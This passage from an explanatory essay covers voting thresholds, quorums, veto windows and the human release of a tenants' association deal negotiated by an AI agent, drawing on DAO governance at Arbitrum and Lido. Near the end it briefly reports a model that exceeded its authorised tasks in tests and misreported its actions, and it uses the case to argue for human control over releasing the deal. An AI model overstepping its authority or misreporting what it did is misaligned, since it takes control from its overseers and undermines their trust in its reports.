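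The 60 percent rule may have rightly stopped a change whose support proved shallow, or it may have wasted the one moment when most voters were ready for it. The two votes can't settle this, because they were four years apart and the campaigns differed. They do show how much a threshold favours the status quo. The existing voting system survived with the support of 42.3 percent of voters, although it had never had to win 60 percent itself. For the tenants, that bias is easier to defend when the package would bind them for years than when rejecting it would leave a leaking roof unrepaired.

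### Quorums and who turns up

A percentage threshold is unclear unless the rules also specify what it is a percentage of. In a group of 100 households, a 70 percent threshold requires 70 votes if it applies to all households. If it applies only to those that vote, it requires 42 votes when 60 households vote and 35 when 50 vote, provided that 50 meets the quorum.

Reported turnout in DAOs varies widely and depends heavily on how it is measured. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites other studies that put average participation at about 6.3 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent in ordinary corporations. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) reports a median of 4.16 percent, counting any member who has ever cast a vote or submitted a proposal on the blockchain. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) reports an average of about 64 percent for a group of DAOs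 on the Internet Computer blockchain, but this is the share of voting power, not of people, so a few large holders who always vote can raise the figure even when almost everyone else doesn't vote.

An association with one vote per household avoids this confusion. The study of governance metrics also found that smaller DAOs tended to have higher participation, which is mildly encouraging for a building of 100 households.

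A quorum set at a fixed percentage of tokens can become harder to meet even when the same people keep voting. In the Arbitrum DAO, a proposal originally needed a quorum as well as more than half the votes. According to Dune's *Arbitrum DAO*, the quorum was 5 percent of all tokens that could be used to vote for constitutional changes, and 3 percent for other decisions. Most of those tokens belonged to people who never voted or appointed a delegate. Chain_L and Euphoria, in *[Constitutional] DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO*, argued for changing the quorum because it was getting harder to reach even when the same delegates voted every time.

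In February 2026 delegates put forward a quorum based on delegated voting power, the votes that token holders have actually assigned to someone. According to a forum post, *24 February, 2026* (2026), the formula is

quorum = min{maximum, max{α × delegated voting power, baseline}}

For constitutional changes, α is 0.5, the baseline is 150 million tokens and the maximum is 450 million. If holders have delegated 320 million tokens, the quorum is 160 million. If delegation falls to 250 million, half is 125 million, so the 150 million baseline applies. The baseline stops a shrinking group of active delegates from binding everyone with ever fewer votes.

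The reform itself had to pass under the old rule. Tally's *[Constitutional] DVP Quorum & Proposal Cancellation* (2026) records 247.9 million votes towards a quorum of 218.85 million, with hardly any against. If delegates holding 30 million of those tokens had not voted, the proposal would have failed despite almost unanimous support. An earlier forum proposal, *DVP-Quorum for ArbitrumDAO*, noted that turnout had risen over the previous year from 40–55 percent to 55–65 percent, and suggested setting the quorum somewhat below that, at 40 to 50 percent of delegated votes.

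Quorums can also reward opponents for not voting. Suppose the tenants need 50 households to vote, 48 support the package and 10 oppose it. If all of them vote, it passes by 48 to 10. If the 10 opponents stay away, turnout is 48 and the package fails. Arbitrum avoids this by counting only votes in favour and abstentions towards its quorum. The tenants could instead require at least 40 yes votes and a majority of the votes cast.

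The Teamsters, the union that represents UPS drivers and warehouse workers in the United States, had a rule that made low turnout count in favour of the negotiators' deal. If fewer than half the members voted, rejecting a contract took two-thirds of the votes. In 2018 about 54 percent of those who voted rejected the UPS contract, but turnout was 44 percent, so the leadership declared the contract ratified. The union abolished the rule in 2021.

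Turnout can also shift the terms that pass, because the households that vote may differ from those that don't. Suppose half of the households that prefer more than 5 percent don't vote, while everyone else does. The largest rise that a simple majority will pass then falls from 10 percent to 7.5. If half of the households that want a small rise don't vote instead, the landlord gets more. A quorum doesn't prevent either distortion, since 75 households vote in both cases. Knocking on the doors of households that haven't voted does more to correct the distortion than raising the quorum.

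### Voting on every offer

Members could also vote during the talks, on each offer before it goes out and on each reply, so that they can influence the terms while the landlord can still change them. Sánchez-Anguix, Julián and colleagues (2016), in *Studying the Impact of Negotiation Environments on Negotiation Teams' Performance*, simulated this with software agents that represented a group of friends booking a hotel in Rome. The friends and the hotel bargained over the price, the cancellation fee, the payment date and a discount at the bar.

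The researchers compared four ways of deciding:

- One representative follows its own preferences and consults nobody.
- Each member suggests an offer, and the one that most members find acceptable goes to the hotel. A majority can accept the hotel's reply.
- Members rank the suggestions, and the one with the most points goes out. Everyone must agree to accept a reply.
- A mediator builds the offer one term at a time, starting with those that seem to matter least to the hotel, until every member is satisfied. Everyone must agree to accept a reply.

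The table shows results for teams of four with very different priorities, when both sides had plenty of time. A score of 1 is the best possible deal for a member.

| How the team decided | Worst-off member, slow hotel | Average member, slow hotel | Rounds, slow hotel | Worst-off member, very fast hotel | Average member, very fast hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 0.12 | 0.45 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
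| Majority voting | 0.28 | 0.57 | 26 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Ranking | 0.37 | 0.56 | 31 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mediated unanimity | 0.49 | 0.72 | 31 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

A "slow" hotel conceded little until its deadline approached, and a "very fast" one made large concessions early. Voting helped the worst-off member most. Against the slow hotel, that member did about four times as well under mediated unanimity as under a representative. Against the very fast hotel, the method made less difference to the average member, because a patient team could wait for a good offer.

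Consulting the whole team led to fewer deals when the team had little time and the hotel had plenty. Against a slow hotel, representatives of teams with similar priorities reached 2,695 deals, while mediated unanimity reached 1,925. The unanimous deals were better, averaging 0.42 compared with 0.32, but representatives had a slightly higher average when failed negotiations were counted as zero.

Larger teams did somewhat worse. When Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues increased team size from four members to eight, the average member's score across all the methods that involved voting fell from 0.70 to 0.67, and the worst-off member's fell from 0.48 to 0.41. The decline was about the same for all those methods, except that mediated unanimity fell further behind the others when members had very different priorities and the hotel conceded quickly.

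The simulations compared voting on every offer only with a representative whom nobody could overrule, not with a single vote at the end. A final vote would have blocked some of that representative's worst deals. The simulated friends also agreed on more than the tenants do. They all wanted a lower price and a bigger discount, and differed only in how much each term mattered to them. Mediated unanimity depends on this agreement, because the mediator can then satisfy everyone by taking the most demanding figure anyone asks for. No such figure exists when one household wants a 2 percent rise with few works and another wants 9 percent with many.

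Voting on every offer is therefore most useful for a small group whose members have different priorities, when there is enough time and the counterparty concedes slowly. It would suit the tenants' committee if the committee included households with different stakes, such as those of a night-shift worker and someone who would lose a kitchen. Having all 100 households vote would be unsuitable because 31 rounds at three days per vote would take 93 days, exceeding the 90-day mandate, and with so many people seeing every offer, the landlord would soon learn each result.

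The whole membership still needs a vote at the end, because a committee can misjudge what the others will accept. The group could also hold a vote during the talks, after the landlord has named a price but before anyone has drafted the contract. Members would choose between two or three outlines, and the agent would use the result to decide what to press for. This would give members some of the power to amend while the landlord is still open to changes, though each household would have to vote one more time.

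## When a deal takes effect: delays, vetoes and exit

Suppose 70 of the 100 households vote for the renovation package. The association still needs rules for when the deal starts, who starts it, and who can stop it before then. It also needs a rule for smaller decisions later, such as a new delivery date for the windows, because the members won't vote on each one.

### What silence means

Most members will not respond to most decisions, so the treatment of silence often settles the outcome. The association can choose among three rules:

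| Rule | If nobody responds | Main risk | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens without a yes vote | The proposal fails | Good proposals fail through neglect | The rent, works inside the home, giving up a legal right |
| The proposal takes effect unless enough members object within a veto window | The proposal passes | Bad terms pass unread | Routine choices within limits the members have approved |
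| The proposal takes effect at once, but members can reverse it | The proposal stays in force | The reversal comes too late | Changes that are cheap to undo |

The third rule works only if members can undo the decision in practice. They can move the builders' start time back by an hour, but they can't put back a wall the builders have removed. Higher rents can be just as hard to recover, since a landlord who has spent the money on windows will resist refunding it. A good test is whether the tenants could undo the term without the landlord's consent.

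*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that rolling back an agent's actions may be impossible when they are consequential and irreversible. Speed adds to the difficulty because people may change their plans around a decision before anyone reverses it. If an agent reschedules one household's kitchen work and the builders rearrange nine other homes around the new date, undoing the change a week later disrupts ten households. In an emergency such as a burst pipe, however, somebody should be able to call a plumber at once, up to a fixed cost, because waiting would do more damage than a wrong decision.

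### The arithmetic of a veto window

Suppose the agent lets the builders store materials in the courtyard for three extra months, and the term will take effect unless members object within a week. Each household has a 3 percent chance of noticing the term and objecting, independently of the others. If one objection is enough to stop it, the chance of stopping it is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.95

or 95 percent. If the rules require five objections, the term survives whenever there are four or fewer. The chances of exactly 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 objections add up to about 82 percent, so the veto works only 18 percent of the time.

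A low threshold also stops good terms. Suppose each household has a 1 percent chance of objecting to a term that benefits the building, because it has misread the notice or holds a grudge against the committee:

| Objections needed | Chance of stopping the bad term | Chance of stopping the good term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 63% |
| 2 | 81% | 26% |
| 3 | 58% | 8% |
| 5 | 18% | 0.3% |

No threshold in the table does well on both counts. A one-objection rule also lets a single household hold up a good deal until it gets a private favour. The association gains more by making bad terms easier to notice than by changing the threshold. If a short, prominent warning raised each household's chance of objecting from 3 to 10 percent, the five-objection rule would stop the bad term 98 percent of the time.

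The association can also limit the effect of a single objection. After one objection, it could extend the window by a week and send the objector's reason to every household, and after five it could put the term to a vote. If the reason raises the chance of an objection to 10 percent, a bad term reaches a vote about 93 percent of the time. A good term is often delayed by a week, but one household can't block it alone.

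The 3 percent in these calculations is an assumption, and the real figure probably falls as members receive more notices. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which includes an experiment with 36 people using an AI coding agent, describes users who stay involved but accept work without properly evaluating it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an agent wears down the capacities that oversight requires. Both papers concern people supervising agents in their own work, and neither measures how often members of a group object. If each member's chance of objecting fell from 3 percent to 1, even the one-objection rule would miss the bad term more than a third of the time.

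Silence is weak evidence of consent. Few Habermolt users revised what their agents had written, and nobody can tell how many of the others agreed with it.

A low objection threshold would also be a mistake after a ratification vote. If the package passes by 70 votes to 30, the losing side can easily find five objectors, and the vote will not have settled the matter. The window after a vote should have the narrower purpose of letting members stop the deal if the signed text differs from the one on the ballot, the tellers miscounted, or the landlord withheld something important, such as an asbestos survey. To reopen the decision for any other reason, the association could require signatures from half of all households. After a 70 to 30 vote, at least 20 of those signatures would have to come from households that had voted yes.

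### Easy Track: routine decisions without a vote

Lido, a service on the Ethereum blockchain, has veto windows built into its software. Customers deposit ether, Ethereum's currency, and receive a token called stETH as a receipt. Lido stakes the ether, which means committing it to help run the network in return for rewards. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on the Lido DAO's decisions.

Many of those decisions were too minor to attract enough voters, so the DAO introduced a faster procedure, which Lido's *Guide to Easy Track* describes. A proposal, called a motion, passes after 72 hours unless holders of at least 0.5 percent of all LDO object. Only authorised committees and operators can start motions, and they use them for matters such as grants, operating limits and payments to existing programmes. Objections still count after the 72 hours if nobody has yet put the motion into effect.

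Lido allows no more than 20 motions to be open at once. A similar cap would be useful for a group with an AI agent, which could otherwise produce hundreds of proposals in a day. Lido also warns that when a motion combines payments to several programmes, disagreement over one blocks them all. The tenants' agent should put each item in its own proposal, so that members who dislike the new bicycle shed don't hold up a repair to the lift.

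Lido's *Optimizing DAO Governance with Easy Track* says that the objection threshold, set at 0.5 percent, can never exceed 5 percent. Even 0.5 percent is substantial compared with turnout, because few LDO holders vote. In an important vote in June 2025, the winning side had about 53.6 million LDO, or 5.35 percent of the total. The objection threshold is about 5 million LDO, more than 9 percent of that winning vote. One large holder can reach it alone, but hundreds of small holders together may not. With one vote per household, the tenants would avoid this inequality, but they should still compare any objection threshold with the number of people who usually respond.

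### Holding an agent's messages before they go out

The same idea can apply to a single message. Zhu and colleagues found that participants preferred the Advisor even though groups earned most on average with the Delegate. As a compromise, they suggest a "draft-and-hold" queue, in which the AI prepares a trade and shows it to the user with its reasons. If the user does nothing during the review period, the software sends the trade.

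Zhu and colleagues have not tested the queue, and no later test seems to have appeared. They also warn that the benefit shrinks if users feel they must audit every action. A tenants' committee that received 40 drafts a day would either spend its evenings reading them or let them go out unread.

Some messages don't commit the tenants to anything, such as a question about the colour of the window frames. The software could send those after two hours in the queue unless a committee member objects. An offer on the rent should stay in the queue until somebody approves it, because a member who hasn't objected may be on a train and not have seen it.

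### Protection against last-minute votes

A delay can also protect a vote from a last-minute surprise. In Lido's main votes, an attacker could cast a large block of votes just before the deadline, leaving the others no time to respond. Lido's *Moving To Two-Phase Voting* describes the remedy, a 120-hour vote in which people can vote for or against during the first 72 hours but only against during the last 48.

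A delay after the vote serves a related purpose. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes how attackers on a blockchain can acquire voting tokens, vote and get rid of the tokens almost instantly. It attributes one such attack, on the Beanstalk project, partly to the lack of an effective delay between the vote and its execution. The tenants' nearest equivalent is a neighbour who arrives in the last five minutes with 20 signed proxies. The association could set an earlier deadline for proxies to give the tellers time to check that the signatures are real.

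### Dual Governance: a delay that grows with the opposition

Lido has a deeper conflict of interest, because LDO holders vote on changes that could harm the customers who stake ether through it. A second mechanism, Dual Governance, lets those customers delay decisions. According to Lido's *Governance Stack*, a proposal that affects the staking service must wait at least three days after LDO holders approve it. If there is little opposition, it can take effect 24 hours after that wait ends.

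Customers object by locking their stETH in an escrow, an account that holds it while the dispute lasts. Once they have locked more than 1 percent of all stETH, the proposal has to wait longer. The Lido contributors sam, pshe and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Governance mechanism design*, gave a formula for the delay in an early version of the plan. If R is the percentage locked, and lies between 1 and 10, then

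delay in days = 5 + 40 × (R − 1)/9

The later documentation has the same limits of 5 and 45 days.

| Share of stETH locked | Delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5 days |
| 2% | 9.4 days |
| 5.5% | 25 days |
| 10% | 45 days |

In the 2024 design, the delay restarts when the DAO submits another proposal, so the DAO can't add a harmful change on the last day. The DAO can also cancel its pending proposals, and customers can take their tokens out of the escrow if they are satisfied. When the delay ends, a further period of up to three days gives everyone notice that the proposals are about to go ahead.

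Opponents with less than 10 percent can therefore delay a decision but can't block it forever. During a short "cooldown", the DAO can carry out pending proposals even if opposition is still above 1 percent. The contributors wanted an active minority to be able to stop a controversial decision just long enough for the less active majority to examine it.

A user in the forum thread *LIP-28 Dual Governance* asked whether one unhappy customer could use the system to delay a useful decision. The reply was that this would be expensive. The security company Runtime Verification put the value of the deposits at $33 billion when it reviewed the design, so 1 percent would have been $330 million. Requiring that much deters frivolous objections, but small customers can delay a decision only if many others, or a few rich ones, agree.

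LDO holders adopted the system in June 2025, with only about 20,000 LDO cast against it. There seems to be no public report of customers triggering the longer delay, so nobody knows how well it would work in a real dispute.

The tenants could adopt the sliding scale for people who are affected by a decision but have no vote, such as subtenants. Two objections from subtenants might delay a change to the building schedule by three days, and ten might delay it by three weeks. The delay would give the committee time to revise the schedule, but the subtenants could not block the renovation outright.

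### Leaving before the deal starts

If more than 10 percent of stETH is still in the escrow when the 45 days end, the dispute turns into what Lido calls a "rage quit". The opponents leave the service with their ether, and the DAO can't carry out its pending proposals until they have left. Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance* explains that opponents can't change their minds once the rage quit begins. After the withdrawal, their ether stays locked for another 60 to 180 days, but in an account that the DAO can't control.

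Without the delay, the right to leave would be of little use. *LDO+stETH dual governance (continuation)*, an earlier proposal, identified the difficulty of "foot voting" as one of Lido's main governance problems, and a mass withdrawal can take weeks or months. If the DAO could act at once, a harmful change would reach customers while they were still waiting to leave. The threat of exit also gives the DAO a reason to compromise, because the DAO earns its fees from customers' deposits.

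Exit works at Lido because a customer's share is easy to separate from everyone else's. Somebody who deposited 10 ether can withdraw roughly that amount, plus rewards, and stake it elsewhere. A tenant household that leaves loses its home, perhaps its children's school, and a rent that may be well below what a new landlord would charge. If moving costs €5,000, a household that leaves to avoid paying an extra €480 a year would need more than ten years to recover the expense, even if it found another flat at the old rent.

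Leaving the association wouldn't help either if the new rent applies to everyone in the building. Citizens face a similar obstacle, because they would have to find another country that will admit them and give up much of their life at home. The people who most need protection from a bad deal are often the least able to leave.

The package can make leaving more realistic. The landlord could pay a household's moving costs, let it end its lease early without a penalty, or offer it an unrenovated flat at the old rent before the works begin. But a household that can't realistically move needs protection where it lives, such as a limit on how much of its income can go on rent. The association shouldn't cite the right to leave as proof that the households that stayed agreed to the deal.

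### Deadlines and the conditional signature

Delay can also cost the other side money. Suppose the agent and the landlord settle the text on 1 June. The association's ten days of review, 14 days of voting and seven-day veto window end on 2 July, but the builder's price expires on 30 June. The landlord can truthfully say that waiting will make the works more expensive.

A landlord negotiating with a tenants' association can invent a deadline so that members vote before they have read the contract. If the landlord says a builder's price is about to expire, the agent should ask to see the quote and report the deadline to the committee. The association can avoid some of this pressure by sharing its own timetable when the talks begin, so that the landlord can ask the builder to hold the price for longer.

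A conditional signature lets both sides sign before the deadline but delays the deal until the members have approved it. The committee and the landlord might sign on 3 June. Under one clause, the works and the rent rise would start only if the members ratify the package and the veto window closes without a valid objection. Under another, the deal would lapse if those conditions were not met by a final date, such as 15 July. Governments do something similar when they sign a treaty months before a parliament ratifies it.

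Signing only "subject to ratification" could leave the landlord free to withdraw, so the contract has to require the landlord to wait until the final date. In England, this promise to wait may also need a deed or a small payment to be binding. The committee also needs authority under the association's rules to sign a conditional contract.

A conditional signature does not oblige the builder to wait. If the builder won't wait, the landlord and tenants could agree in advance who would cover a price rise of, say, 2 percent. The ballot paper should explain that the signatures are conditional, because members who hear that the committee has already signed may think their vote is a formality.

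### Who counts the votes and releases the deal

An agent instructed to reach a deal should not decide whether the members have accepted it, and neither should the committee members who negotiated the terms. The association can appoint two tellers, one who supports the deal and one who opposes it, to count the ballots separately and report a result only if their totals match.

An outside lawyer could hold the signed contract and release it after checking that the vote met the threshold and quorum and that no valid objection is outstanding. The lawyer must also check that the contract is the one the members voted on. Software can turn the file into a short code, called a hash, which changes if anybody alters even one character. If the ballot paper shows the hash of the final text, the lawyer can calculate the hash of the signed file and check that the two match.

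Anyone can put a successful Lido Easy Track motion into effect, because the software checks whether it has passed, so no official can delay a motion by refusing to process it. When several people must approve the start of a motion, Lido tells them to check the destination and the underlying instructions before they sign. The tenants' lawyer should likewise read a file called "final version" before signing, since the name doesn't guarantee the contents.

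The agent should therefore have no password or signing key that lets it release the deal by itself. Its own restraint is not enough of a safeguard. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI held back the model in September 2026 after it exceeded its authorised tasks in tests and sometimes misreported its actions.

Some proposals would eventually remove the human release altogether. In *QOC DAO*, Jansen and Verdot (2025) describe three stages. People first score the options against agreed criteria, then AI agents do the scoring while people keep the final decision, and finally the agents handle the whole process. Jansen and Verdot expect better records of why a group decided as it did, which could help at every stage. But these records do not let members stop a deal before it starts, and Jansen and Verdot acknowledge that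 full automation would require a level of trust in AI that does not yet exist.

### Fixed code or an agent that interprets the rules

Lido's software applies fixed rules, so people can predict what it will do. Runtime Verification proved a maximum length for Dual Governance's delay, assuming that no rage quit begins and that each step starts as soon as the rules allow. Nobody could prove a similar limit for a language model asked to wait "a reasonable time".

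Lido's system was built to avoid relying on anyone's discretion, but fixed rules can contain mistakes, so it also has an emergency committee of seven. Four members can activate an emergency mode, after which five can carry out pending proposals or switch Dual Governance off. The committee's power was due to expire in June 2026, but a proposal in the *LIP-28 Dual Governance* thread would extend it by a year, partly because AI tools are finding flaws in such software faster.

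The governance scholar Nathan Schneider long believed that online communities needed fixed software to take power away from whoever ran the server. In *Constitutional agents for online governance* (2026), he describes reluctantly changing his mind and makes a case for much more central discretion. In his proposal, communities would write a constitution in ordinary language, covering both their procedures and their values, and an AI agent with administrative powers would carry it out.

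Schneider's argument is mainly practical. Fixed systems are hard to build, and people find ways to follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Complicated rules also return power to the few who understand them. A constitution in plain language would let members without technical skills write and change the rules. He was partly influenced by the long, readable document that Anthropic uses to guide its Claude models, which is mostly explanation rather than commands.

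Suppose the tenants' rules set a seven-day veto window, and the building loses its internet connection for four of those days. Fixed code would still close the window after seven days. An agent that understood the rule's purpose could see that members hadn't had a fair chance to object and extend the window. But the same freedom would let it treat a message reading "I'm not happy about the dust" as a complaint rather than an objection, and let the deal go ahead.

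Schneider accepts that such agents have biases and may respond differently to identical instructions. He suggests checks such as a supermajority vote to overrule the agent, but reports no test of the idea. Such a vote would be a weak check on putting a deal into effect. If overruling the agent required two-thirds of the 100 households, 34 could keep its decision in force even if the other 66 opposed it, and the builders might start work before anyone had counted the votes.

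The association could instead let the agent use its judgement only to delay. If an objection seems unclear or the window seems to have been unfair, the agent can pause the release and ask the tellers to decide. The deal starts only when all the fixed conditions are met and the lawyer hands over the contract. A mistaken pause might delay the tenants' deal by a few days, and the rules can limit how long the pause lasts.
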